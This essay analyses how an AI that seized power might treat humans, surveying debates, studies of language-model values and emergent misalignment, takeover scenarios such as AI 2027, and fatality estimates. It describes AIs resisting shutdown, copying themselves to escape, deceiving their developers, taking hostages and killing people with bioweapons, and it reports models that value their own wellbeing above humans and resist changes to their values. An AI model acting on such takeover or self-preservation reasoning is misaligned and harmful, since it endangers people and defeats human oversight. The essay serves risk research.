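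A rough model shows why messy preferences make some concern for people more likely. Suppose that an AI has a thousand independent preferences, each with a one in a thousand chance of including some concern for people. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. With only ten preferences, it is 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and independence is a generous assumption, since the same training shapes all of an AI's preferences. The same calculation also applies to dislike of people. An AI with a thousand odd preferences might have one for people living and another for people being gone, and it would act on the stronger one.

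People are the only example so far of a highly intelligent species, and they do care a little about weaker creatures. Christiano thinks that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on them, and a millionth is about $100 million a year. Any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether it would be kind, so people aren't asking about kindness just because they happen to have it. Their example would be weaker evidence if the question were whether AIs would enjoy art, which people might ask only because they enjoy it themselves.

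Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. For example, early humans lived by trading favours and understood others by imagining themselves in their place. He doubts that machine learning would repeat these accidents. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from them, because a trait with ten separate causes is less of a fluke than a trait with one. He adds that training gives AIs other causes of kindness, since they learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and their trainers reward them for seeming kind. But he partly accepts Yudkowsky's argument that evolution shaped people's feelings while they were still fairly unintelligent, whereas developers will keep training AIs as they become highly intelligent. That training could gradually reduce an AI's kindness if being kind ever lowered its score.

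Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as full alignment, which means getting an AI to want what its developers intend. His claim is about an AI that has reached its full capabilities and thought through its preferences, so today's chatbots being pleasant doesn't refute it. He bases it partly on the "fragility of value", the idea that a powerful AI with a slightly wrong description of what people value would create a future with almost nothing of value.

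Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something rather like people. But such an AI might build an improved copy of humanity and let the original die. In his reply to Christiano, he compares this to people who set out to preserve the environment and end up changing it deeply, perhaps to stop wild animals from suffering. Even an AI that sets aside only a trillionth of its resources for people will spend it on something else if it finds a similar project it likes better. Soares says he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could instead teach them the meaning of friendship.

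Christiano finds this an odd picture of helpfulness, because most helpers would try something else if they learned that a creature considered their help as bad as murder. Another participant in the debate added that a helper who wasn't sure what a creature wanted could just leave it alone. Soares answered that people might welcome each change an AI offered and still end up as something they would have rejected at the start. The exchange nevertheless moved him a little towards thinking that an uncontrolled AI would warp people rather than kill them.

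Christiano has the stronger argument about survival, because an AI doesn't need to understand people's deepest wishes to avoid killing them. But neither side can show what an AI would want after revising its own preferences, and an AI's slight care for people would protect them only if it lasted through that revision.

### How human-like would an AI's motives be?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that current methods would give an AI a complicated mix of strange drives, and that the world it liked best would be worthless to people. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, accepts that AIs may turn out strange but doubts that strangeness alone would lead to disaster. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that alien motives are a problem in an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, but that slightly flawed human motives would be too. Carlsmith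 wants developers to aim instead for AIs that follow instructions safely.

This is a reason to hope that people can keep control. It is less comforting once control is lost, because an AI that has seized power is likely to be the kind he warns about.

Carlsmith also points out a difference between evolution and AI training that still matters after a takeover. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't adopt it as a goal. A language model, by contrast, learns concepts such as goodness from an enormous amount of human writing before developers start to shape its goals. Care for people, in something like the human sense, is therefore at least available for training to reinforce.

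Human-like motives could also make matters worse. Carlsmith remarks that an AI's situation would be very disturbing for a human being. Developers copy, test and retrain models without asking them, and an AI that reacted like a person might resent this.

### What language models say lives are worth

Existing models offer some evidence about what training does to an AI's values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first option.

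The researchers then gave every outcome *x* an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ². They chose these numbers so that the chance of a model preferring *x* to *y* came as close as possible to

**Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),**

where Φ is the standard normal curve that turns a gap in utility into a probability. If the formula predicts a model's choices well, those choices fit a single ranking. It worked better for larger models. The largest had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, less than 1 per cent of the time.

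The team compared lives by varying the number *N* in each group and fitting the curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*. They found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

These results are ugly, but GPT-4o gave human lives some weight, which a wholly indifferent AI would not do. If a superhuman AI with the same values could spare everyone while giving up almost nothing, it would seldom have to choose between American and Japanese lives.

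The shape of the curve is a less obvious worry. If the value an AI places on keeping people alive is logarithmic, each doubling of the population adds the same amount, so going from four billion people to eight billion is worth no more than going from one person to two. If a single survivor counts as zero, an AI that kept 5,000 people alive would get 37 per cent of the value of keeping eight billion alive. The last billion people would add only 0.6 per cent. Nobody has shown that the curve holds for such large numbers, but an AI with preferences like these could care about people and still let most of them die to save itself a small loss.

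Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be more averse to gaining power by force, though some capable models were exceptions. Larger models objected more to future changes in their own values. If a superhuman AI did the same, it would preserve whatever care or dislike it had for people.

Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the models' values are so orderly. They took statements from the original list and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, making 100 "ladders" of seven steps. A model that prefers one statement to another should choose a stronger version of it at least as often. The researchers had the models choose between every step and 30 other statements, 20 times each. Averaged over 16 model set-ups, only 59.5 per cent of the resulting curves rose without a dip as the statements got stronger.

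Larger models didn't reliably score higher. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, with reasoning switched off, the smallest model scored 25 per cent, the middle one 54 and the largest 41. All three did better when they could reason before answering.

The test is strict, because a single small dip fails it, and the curves mostly rose overall. The models did best on statements about life and species, where those with reasoning switched on passed 89 per cent of the time, so their preferences about living things may be among their steadier ones. But Ajavi and colleagues left out outcomes that could vary only in quantity, so they didn't retest the exchange rates between lives.

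A model's stated preferences may be consistent and still have little effect on what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the original method on seven newer models. The resulting rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for checking, but the paper still reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. A model's stated concern for human lives is therefore weak evidence that it would give up anything to save them.

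### Aliens, tests and distant cooperation

An AI that does not care about people might still spare them because someone else does. It would lose something if they died, so they count as useful by the test used for the other cases, though their value to the AI would depend on a third party's concern for them and not on any work they could do.

Trade with aliens is the simplest example. An AI spreading through space might expect to meet civilisations that wanted living humans, or accurate records of human minds, out of sympathy or curiosity. If those civilisations might offer something the AI wanted in exchange, it would have a reason to keep some people alive, or at least to scan their brains before killing them.

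Soares agrees that an AI might plausibly store people's minds and sell them to aliens. He doesn't consider this much of an escape, since the people would die first and the sale might come a billion years later. When a commenter asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to want a human zoo, the suggested answer was that there may be many kinds of aliens, so some could care even if the average one didn't. But the buyer might not be kind, and one who wanted only a sample would have no use for eight billion people.

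An AI might also spare people because it suspects it is being tested. Christiano imagines a future in which people keep control and later simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won an easy victory over humanity, then give real resources to any AI that treats the simulated humans kindly. An AI that had just taken over would have to wonder whether it was in such a simulation. Suppose it puts the chance at *p*, the reward is a share *R* of the resources it could otherwise hope for, and it would lose a share *c* by sparing people. It would then do better to spare them whenever *p* × *R* is greater than *c*. If *c* is a billionth and *R* is a millionth, *p* has to be above one in a thousand.

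The strength of this offer depends on how likely humanity is to keep control of such an AI. If nearly every civilisation that builds one loses control of it, few are left to run tests, and *p* is tiny. The simulation would also have to fool a superhuman AI, or at least leave it unsure whether it was in one. An AI that did respond to the offer might spare people only until it was sure nobody was watching. An AI might also ignore all such offers as a policy, which would remove people's reason for making them.

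The most abstract incentive comes from agents so far away that the AI will never meet them. Supporters call this "evidential cooperation in large worlds", or ECL. For example, two copies of a program might be in separate rooms, where each can give up 1 point to give the other 10. They run the same code, so they will make the same choice even though neither can influence the other. Each gains 9 points if both give and nothing if neither does.

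In a large enough universe, an AI might have many distant counterparts that reason much as it does. If the AI helps with something its counterparts value, that is evidence that they are helping with something it values. Christiano thinks this would be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters greatly to an evolved civilisation.

Soares says ECL has seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has looked at it closely, though he didn't give his reasons in that discussion. Many decision theorists think an agent should count only what it causes, and the AI's choice doesn't cause the distant agents to do anything. The agents most like the AI may also be other uncontrolled AIs with no interest in people. The evolved civilisations that would want people to survive might reason quite differently from the AI, or might prefer it to spend its effort on something else.

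No experiment provides evidence about any of these incentives. A commenter on Soares's post complained that relying on them is giving up, because they depend so little on what people do now. That is a good reason not to plan around them, but it doesn't affect the chance that they would work.

### Hostility and harmful interest

Christiano lists simple dislike among the reasons an AI might kill people. An AI could also take a harmful interest in people without disliking them. Training rewards language models for answers that people approve of, so an AI might come to want approval for its own sake. It could get more approval by drugging people or breeding them to be grateful, or it might find a substitute that gave more approval than real people can. Yudkowsky compares this to people inventing ice cream. Evolution gave them a taste for sugar and fat because it led them to nourishing food, and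 they went on to satisfy that taste with something their ancestors had never eaten.

An AI might instead want to improve people. It could make them calmer or more talkative, or remove their capacity for boredom, and consider this a kindness. If it changed them gradually, the population would have less and less in common with the people who lost control, though there might be no moment at which anyone died.

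People could suffer because an AI cares about them. Suppose that one AI would give up a millionth of its resources to protect people. A rival that cared nothing for them could threaten to torture them unless it received that millionth. If the first AI refused, the rival might carry out the threat so that others would believe its next one. The first AI could protect people by refusing all such demands, as some governments try to do with kidnappers, but only if its rivals were convinced that it would never give in.

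An AI might also want people to suffer. Captives kept for their usefulness have some protection because misery is seldom productive, but the captives of this AI would lack that protection. The AI would have a reason to keep large numbers of people alive, create digital ones and stop them from killing themselves. This would be the worst kind of s-risk. The AI's goal would have to be unusually specific, since most strange preferences would have nothing to do with human pain.

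### Models that said AIs should enslave people

Developers can accidentally produce something that resembles hostility, as Jan Betley and colleagues found in "Emergent Misalignment" (2025). They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to make it write programs with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's summary, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it sometimes suggested that AIs should enslave humans. Fortune (2025) quotes their finding that such models also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

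Carlsmith describes the result as if the model had inferred what sort of person would write such code and then played that character. Quanta Magazine reported in August 2025 that researchers at Imperial College London had got higher rates of misalignment by replacing the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even extreme sports. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes other experiments that traced the effect to a single direction in a model's internal activity. When that direction was added to a normal model, up to half of its answers became misaligned. Taking it out of a misaligned model removed the problem.

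The 20 per cent figure overstates how often the models were hostile. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran a much larger test, in which models completed 240 unfinished sentences. In one, the speaker had been betrayed by someone they trusted. A model trained on secure code had the speaker end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code had the speaker hunt the person down with a gun. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

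Larger models were more susceptible overall, which is a bad sign if the pattern continues. But the misalignment came late in training, after the models had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the coding skill.

The results also depend on how researchers mark the answers, which they usually have another AI model do. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, marked the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, after which 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Any unusual training may therefore make a model behave slightly worse, and only misalignment above that level is evidence of an effect specific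 to insecure code.

A low score can be misleading too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mix of insecure code and examples of good behaviour. They seemed aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the instructions mentioned coding. These answers became more common as the share of insecure code rose.

All these models only talked about harming people, and a model that gives a hostile answer one time in five or one in sixteen doesn't have a settled goal. The experiments are better evidence that training can bring out hostility that no developer asked for, possibly because models imitate the hostile characters common in human writing. The slavery answers also suggest that a hostile AI might want to keep people alive as slaves rather than kill everyone.

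### What each attitude means for survival

An AI could want humanity to survive without caring what people want. A zookeeper trying to preserve a species needs a healthy breeding group, and will move, mate or sedate individual animals without their consent. Similarly, an AI might save humanity from extinction but let nearly everyone die, and keep the rest in conditions they hated. The table gives rough judgements of who would survive if each kind of preference were strong enough to control what the AI did.

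| What the AI wants | Who survives | How survivors could fare badly |
|---|---|---|
| People to get what they want | Probably nearly everyone | The AI grants hasty wishes or misreads them |
| The human species to exist | Perhaps a few thousand | They live as captives in a breeding programme |
| Something rather like people | Possibly nobody now alive | The AI remakes them until little of the original is left |
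| A reward from someone who cares | As many as that party asks for, or only stored minds | The buyer may have cruel purposes |
| People to be gone | Nobody, if it can find them all | Those in hiding live as fugitives |
| People to suffer or submit | As many as the AI wants to dominate | They may suffer without being able to die |

The first two attitudes are easy to confuse because both count as caring about people. They differ in how the AI would respond if the survivors refused its help or asked to be left alone.

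How strongly an AI cares about people matters as much as the kind of care it has. Slight care could protect people from a mature AI that lost only a billionth of its resources by sparing them, but would be far too weak to restrain a young AI fighting for control. In the earlier example of a weak AI that expected to win a war, killing people reduced its expected loss from 25 points in 100 to 15. It would have held back only if it valued their lives at a tenth or more of everything it hoped to achieve. An AI that cared slightly might therefore kill billions of people on its way to power and then look after the survivors.

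## Classifying whole scenarios, in which the class changes over time

If an AI killed billions of people while taking power and then looked after the survivors, its treatment of people would have reversed because its circumstances changed, even though its goals stayed the same. An engineer at a power station that supplies the AI is useful to it as long as the turbines need her. When the AI seizes power, she is also a threat, because she can stop the turbines. Once robots run the station and nobody can interfere with it, she is neither useful nor a threat. Any single label for the whole scenario would be wrong for much of it.

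### What moves people from one class to another

Robots that can replace human labour change people's position more than anything else does, and they don't have to replace all of that labour. An AI can manage without people once machines can keep it running and build more machines, even if billions of people still have jobs.

Those two dates could be years apart, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that there are no robots at first, and that factories start by making a million a month and double their output every six months. They would take more than four years to build one robot for each of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. But suppose that only 100 million people do work that the AI can't go without, and that one robot can replace four of them because it never sleeps. The AI would then need only 25 million robots, which the factories would build in about a year. The 100 million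 is a guess, but whatever the true number, an AI would need to replace far fewer workers than the whole economy employs.

People stop being a threat to the AI when they can no longer shut it down, damage it badly or build a rival. That could happen well after the robots are ready, or before, for instance if the AI had secretly taken control of the government.

If the AI becomes safe from people while it still needs their labour, they go straight from useful to irrelevant. There is then never a time when it could do without them and would also make itself safer by killing them all. If robots that can replace human workers come first, there is a period when the AI no longer needs people but they can still threaten it. An AI that acts in self-defence is most likely to try to kill everyone during that period.

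### Turchin and Denkenberger's levels of AI power

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts several dozen possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes them, such as a careless programmer or the AI itself. Because an AI's power tends to rise with time, its level gives some idea of how long people have to prepare. "Narrow" AI can't improve itself, though it may be superhuman at one task. "Young" AI is somewhat more capable than people and is improving itself, but still has to fight for its survival. "Mature" AI has taken over the Earth.

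Most of the reasons Turchin and Denkenberger give for an AI to kill people deliberately apply while it is young. A young AI is short of time, because its owners might switch it off and rivals might appear. The two authors therefore expect its final goal to make little difference at first. A paperclip maximiser and a truly benevolent AI would both be securing themselves, though the benevolent one might choose a gentler method if that didn't risk its success. If the authors are right, knowing an AI's goals would be little help in predicting how it would treat people while it was seizing power.

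They give three reasons why a young AI might kill everyone. First, people might attack it, perhaps even with nuclear weapons. Second, other teams might build a rival. Third, an AI that understood human psychology poorly might kill people to make the world simpler and easier to predict.

The first AI might have to deal with rivals very soon. Turchin and Denkenberger guess that about 100 teams are within two years of each other, which puts about seven days between one team's success and the next. A week may be too short for the first AI to gain a decisive lead, so it might resort to something crude, such as provoking a nuclear war. But the estimate depends heavily on the number of teams, and with ten serious contenders the gap would be more than ten weeks.

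A young AI also has a reason to keep people alive. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that it might enslave people to build its infrastructure, though it might need only a few of them, and only until it mastered nanotechnology. They don't say how the AI would weigh this against its reasons for killing people, but that probably depends on whether it has robots yet.

After taking over, the AI might ignore humanity and move its projects into space. Turchin and Denkenberger expect it to leave behind an "AI nanny" to stop people from building another AI or space weapons. If people attacked its Dyson sphere, it would stop ignoring them and probably sterilise the Earth. People can therefore go from being irrelevant to being a threat again. The AI might even provoke such an attack through neglect, since people whose sunlight it blocked would have little to lose by fighting.

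Turchin and Denkenberger think a mature AI is less likely to kill people for their atoms than earlier writers supposed, because it has many reasons to keep people alive. Keeping the whole planet intact would mean giving up more resources than sparing people would. Water, volcanoes and moving continents have concentrated many rare elements into ores that asteroids lack, so large projects in space might require dismantling the Earth.

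The paper lists possibilities without estimating how likely each one is. Its timetable comes from a 2017 survey of researchers and now looks slow, but the order of the stages doesn't depend on the dates. The stages don't match the three classes exactly, since people can be both useful and threatening to the same young AI.

### *AI 2027* and Tegmark's outcomes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a much more detailed story, with two endings. In the "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its AI, Agent-4, is working against it. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 anyway, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

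By December 2027, Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup, but people could probably still shut it down. It deals with this threat by giving excellent advice and lobbying until officials trust it. In 2028, workers build its factories, taking instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The robot economy could double in about a year on its own, but it doubles faster by trading with the human economy, so people are still useful to the AI.

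In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves both AIs. People are no longer needed outside a few niche industries, though they live in luxury on a basic income. By early 2030, robots and factories have filled the special economic zones and much of the ocean. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills most people within hours using biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

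The killing fits "irrelevant" better than "threatening", although it looks like an attack on an enemy. People have hardly any power to resist by then. Consensus-1 wants room for its factories and finds people "too much of an impediment", like the ants on the route of the motorway. This classification is somewhat uncertain, because Agent-4 designed its successor to eliminate potential threats, among other things, and the drones also kill people in bunkers, who take up very little land.

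The story also shows that avoiding the gap between robots and security isn't enough to save people. People lose their last plausible chance of control at the end of 2027, at least a year before robots make them obsolete. Consensus-1 therefore has little reason to kill them in self-defence, but it still wants their land.

*Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes a dozen possible futures in far less detail. In its "conquerors" outcome, the AI gets rid of people because it sees them as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. Tegmark suggests, for example, that it might worry about people's unreliable control of thousands of hydrogen bombs. In the "zookeeper" outcome, the AI keeps some people as an entertaining curiosity, much as people keep pandas. These people are useful to the AI if the entertainment serves some other goal. If the AI simply likes having people around,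 it has a preference about people, which the three classes leave out.

The table compares these futures with one without a seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence as AIs replace them in one role after another.

| Scenario and phase | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, late 2027 | Useful and threatening | People supply computing power and authority, but could still shut the AI down |
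| 2028 | Mainly useful | Workers build its factories, and trade speeds up its growth |
| 2029 | Nearly irrelevant | Robots do almost all the work, and people can't win a fight |
| Mid-2030 | Irrelevant, but in the way | The AI wants the land for industry |
| After the killing | Irrelevant | It keeps brain scans for study or revival, which requires no living people |
| *Gradual Disempowerment*, at the start | Useful | Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers |
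| People lose relative influence | Less and less useful | AIs do most of the work and make most of the decisions |
| People can't meet basic needs | Irrelevant to the economy, threatening to some states | AIs outbid people for land and energy, and states may treat human decisions as a security risk |
| Tegmark's conquerors, before the killing | Unknown | He says too little about how the AI gained power |
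| During the killing | Threatening or irrelevant | It depends whether the AI fears people or only wants what they use |
| Tegmark's zookeeper, before captivity | Unknown | He says too little about how the AI gained power |
| In captivity | Useful, or outside the classes | It depends whether amusement serves another goal |

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their scenario to explain that they don't know when developers will build AGI. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. A later date wouldn't by itself change the classes, which depend on the order of events.

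Kokotajlo has also admitted that the other ending, "slowdown", is flawed because Agent-4 doesn't resist when people decide to shut it down. His comment accompanies the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a new scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 does fight back. This change matters more for classifying the story, because people threaten an AI most when they are about to shut it down, and there is hardly any struggle at that point in the original ending.

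Critics have also asked why people in the race ending have so little to fight with. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed that individuals should have their own loyal, locally run AIs. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo replied that nobody in the race ending works out how to make AIs loyal to anyone. People with loyal AIs would remain a threat to Consensus-1 for longer. They might win, but Consensus-1 would also have more reason to attack them early.

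### Gradual disempowerment as a test of the scheme

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people largely because they depend on people. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies therefore need people to make things and to buy them. Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and run offices, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, so they can become less responsive to them.

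AI could remove this dependence without anyone planning it. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't. As people lose their wages, they have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes. This would protect people from the market but make them more vulnerable to the state, which has its own reasons to replace them.

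People might get richer for a while. Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while people's share of all income falls from 100 per cent to 10. Their income would double, but if the price of land rose as fast as the economy, they could buy only a tenth as much of it. For things in fixed supply, people's share of income matters more than the amount. In this way, what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, could turn into absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs.

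The AIs in this scenario need not want anything from people or fear them, and each could be doing exactly what its owner asked. The three classes still describe what happens if one applies them to companies and states instead of to the AIs, according to whether those institutions gain from having people around. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids the problem by classifying causes instead of attitudes. It codes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents.

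But the scheme was built for takeovers, in which people have already lost control and their class helps determine what happens to them next. In gradual disempowerment, cause and effect are reversed, and people lose control because they have become irrelevant. Slight care is also less reassuring in this case. An AI might be willing to spend a millionth of its resources on people but have no resources of its own, only a job at a company that would lose money by spending money on them.

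In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises the argument for leaving out resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down, so their society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can choose not to walk through. People also act on what they expect, as when customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could be enough to cause a social upheaval before the AI exists.

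This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the decline proceeds, though Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics, and states with AI surveillance could stop protests before they began. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to fight back, but not to expect them to win. If he is right, the classification needs another entry, because people who fought back would threaten the institutions that benefited from AI instead of passing quietly from useful to irrelevant.

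Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI do what its designers intend is not enough, because the people using it are under competitive pressure. An AI that truly served a company might warn it that automation would eventually impoverish everyone, but the company would still lose business if it alone stopped automating. The warning would be much more useful if AIs could also help people reach agreements that bound every company and state.

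### Several AIs and several groups of people

Even at a single moment, people may not all belong to the same class. An occupying army might keep a city's engineers at work while it imprisons the officers, and an AI could make the same distinction.

The new AI Futures Project scenario has several AIs and several groups of people. Facing shutdown in America, Agent-4 spreads copies of itself online and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries accept, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. These countries are useful to Agent-4 because they can give it computing power, military technology and influence. The United States is a threat because it has the most computing power and will soon have a stronger AI, Elara-3, which is aligned and aims to protect people. The main Chinese AI, Deep-2, is misaligned and cooperates with Agent-4.

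Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent, and much of that chance depends on turning people against each other. They threaten war, then offer to leave the Earth alone in exchange for three quarters of space. They get more than their strength would justify, partly because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. In this scenario, people are useful to the misaligned AIs as hostages, a danger that Turchin and Denkenberger also describe.

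Once the deal is safe, Agent-4 no longer needs the host governments, whose rulers realize this too late. Elara-3 later helps to overthrow the authoritarian governments among them, including China's, but their people survive. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the events are a little too fast and too optimistic, and the scenario's main author is more hopeful about alignment than the rest of the group. The scenario still illustrates why a classification has to name the AI, the group of people and the phase. With three AIs, two blocs of countries and three phases, the classification already needs 18 entries.

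### Common mistakes

Classifying a scenario only by its final state can hide an earlier period when the AI still gained from people's cooperation. *AI 2027* has such a period, because people spend 2028 building the factories that make them unnecessary. Tegmark's conquerors scenario might not have one, though it also ends with people gone and "irrelevant" might seem an adequate label for both.

Judging by how well people live is just as misleading, because a comfortable phase is evidence of goodwill only if the AI would have something to gain by ending it. In 2029, the people in *AI 2027* have a basic income, cures for most diseases and endless entertainment. Consensus-1 is waiting because it can improve its chances by gathering more power first, not because it needs people or cares about them.

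An AI's methods can also suggest the wrong class. Killing people with biological weapons or drones suggests that the AI sees them as a threat, but it could use the same weapons to clear land. An AI that feared people might only take away their computers. Anyone classifying a scenario should ask what the AI would have done if people had been harmless, and what it would have done if they had lived somewhere it didn't want to build.

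If a writer leaves out a phase, its class should be recorded as "unknown". Tegmark's zookeeper, for example, might have enslaved people before putting them on display, or it might have taken over without their noticing. Even a detailed scenario reflects its writers' choices. Kokotajlo and colleagues explored many other branches, and they compare predicting an AI more capable than the best humans to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. If nine out of ten published scenarios ended with people irrelevant, that would show what their writers found plausible, not that the ending had a 90 per cent chance of happening.

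## Estimating how many people survive

A few forecasters have estimated how many people would survive an AI takeover. The most detailed estimate is in Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* for Redwood Research. He guesses that a takeover would have a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that it would kill about half of the people alive at the time, averaged over outcomes that range from hardly any deaths to no survivors.

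Greenblatt usually takes the optimistic side in arguments about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but he started writing the notes to explain why his estimates were much higher than someone else's.

### Who counts as dead

Greenblatt's figures assume that a takeover has happened, so they don't measure how likely one is. He too defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. He excludes cases where AIs gain that power by trading with people and mostly keep their agreements, which puts much of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe outside his estimate. He also excludes futures in which uploaded humans hold an appreciable share of the power.

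He also counts someone as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent and the change either turns them into a very different person or is one they would consider about as bad as dying. By this definition, everyone would count as dead if an AI rewired their brains to make them approve of it.

Extinction means that every human is dead, in this sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. A captive population that died out after 400 years wouldn't count. The estimate also doesn't cover how survivors live. Greenblatt notes that some of them could face something as bad as death or worse, so an s-risk could occur even if few people die.

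The comments on the LessWrong copy of the Redwood Research notes include a long argument about uploads. One commenter thought an AI hoping to sell humans to aliens would scan and store them, because it could later rebuild them to suit the buyer. Greenblatt replied that keeping people physically alive would take few extra resources, and that he expected much of the effort to save them to come from respect for what they wanted. He agreed that a stored mind nobody ever runs is dead. He thought his totals would change little if he counted every upload without informed consent as a death, including uploads that people would accept on reflection.

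### The three causes of death

Greenblatt thinks people could die because industrial expansion destroys what they need to live, because killing them helps the AI gain or keep power, or because the AI actively wants them dead or drastically changed.

For industrial expansion, he estimates a chance of about 85 per cent that the AI has at least some motive to keep people alive. The motive could be slight care for them or rewards from others, such as aliens who would pay for living humans. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a weak motive isn't enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing its rivals or never acts on it. A weak motive therefore exists and is enough in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 per cent of cases.

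He first lowers the 20 per cent to 15, because there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for people, which would probably overcome those obstacles. That raises the product to 72 per cent, and he then adds a little more for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. The last figure equals the chance that the AI has no motive to spare people, which fits his view that such an AI would let everyone die, though he doesn't say he got the figure this way.

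His expected death toll from industry is about 30 per cent of humanity. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points, cases in which a large share dies but some people survive contribute 7, and milder cases contribute roughly 7.

He guesses that the takeover itself, including failed attempts along the way, kills 25 per cent of people on average and has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, if industrial expansion hasn't already done so. Active motives add an 8 per cent chance of many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. He doesn't turn the 8 per cent into an expected death toll, but a reasonable estimate is 7 per cent of humanity if about 70 per cent of people die in the cases short of extinction, as his industrial figures imply.

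| Cause of death | What people are to the AI | Chance of extinction | Average share who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | Irrelevant | 15% | About 30% |
| Taking or keeping power | Threatening | 5%, if industry hasn't caused it | 25%, if industry hasn't killed everyone |
| Wanting people dead or changed | Outside the three classes | 4% | About 7% |

The useful class has no row because usefulness is a reason to keep people alive. The estimate includes usefulness through the AI's possible need for human allies during a takeover, and through payments from aliens or other outsiders. The industrial figures leave out people's labour, which is reasonable if the AI already holds effectively all power but not if it still needs engineers.

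### Rebuilding the totals

If the three causes are independent, the chance that humanity avoids extinction is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 78 per cent. That makes extinction 22 per cent likely, which Greenblatt rounds up to about 25. He then estimates that in the other 75 per cent of cases about 35 per cent of people die, so the expected toll is

**0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.**

He doesn't show how he reached the 35 per cent, but multiplying the average survival rates gives a quick check. These are about 71 per cent for industrial expansion, 75 per cent for the takeover and 93 per cent for active motives. Their product is 50 per cent, almost exactly his answer.

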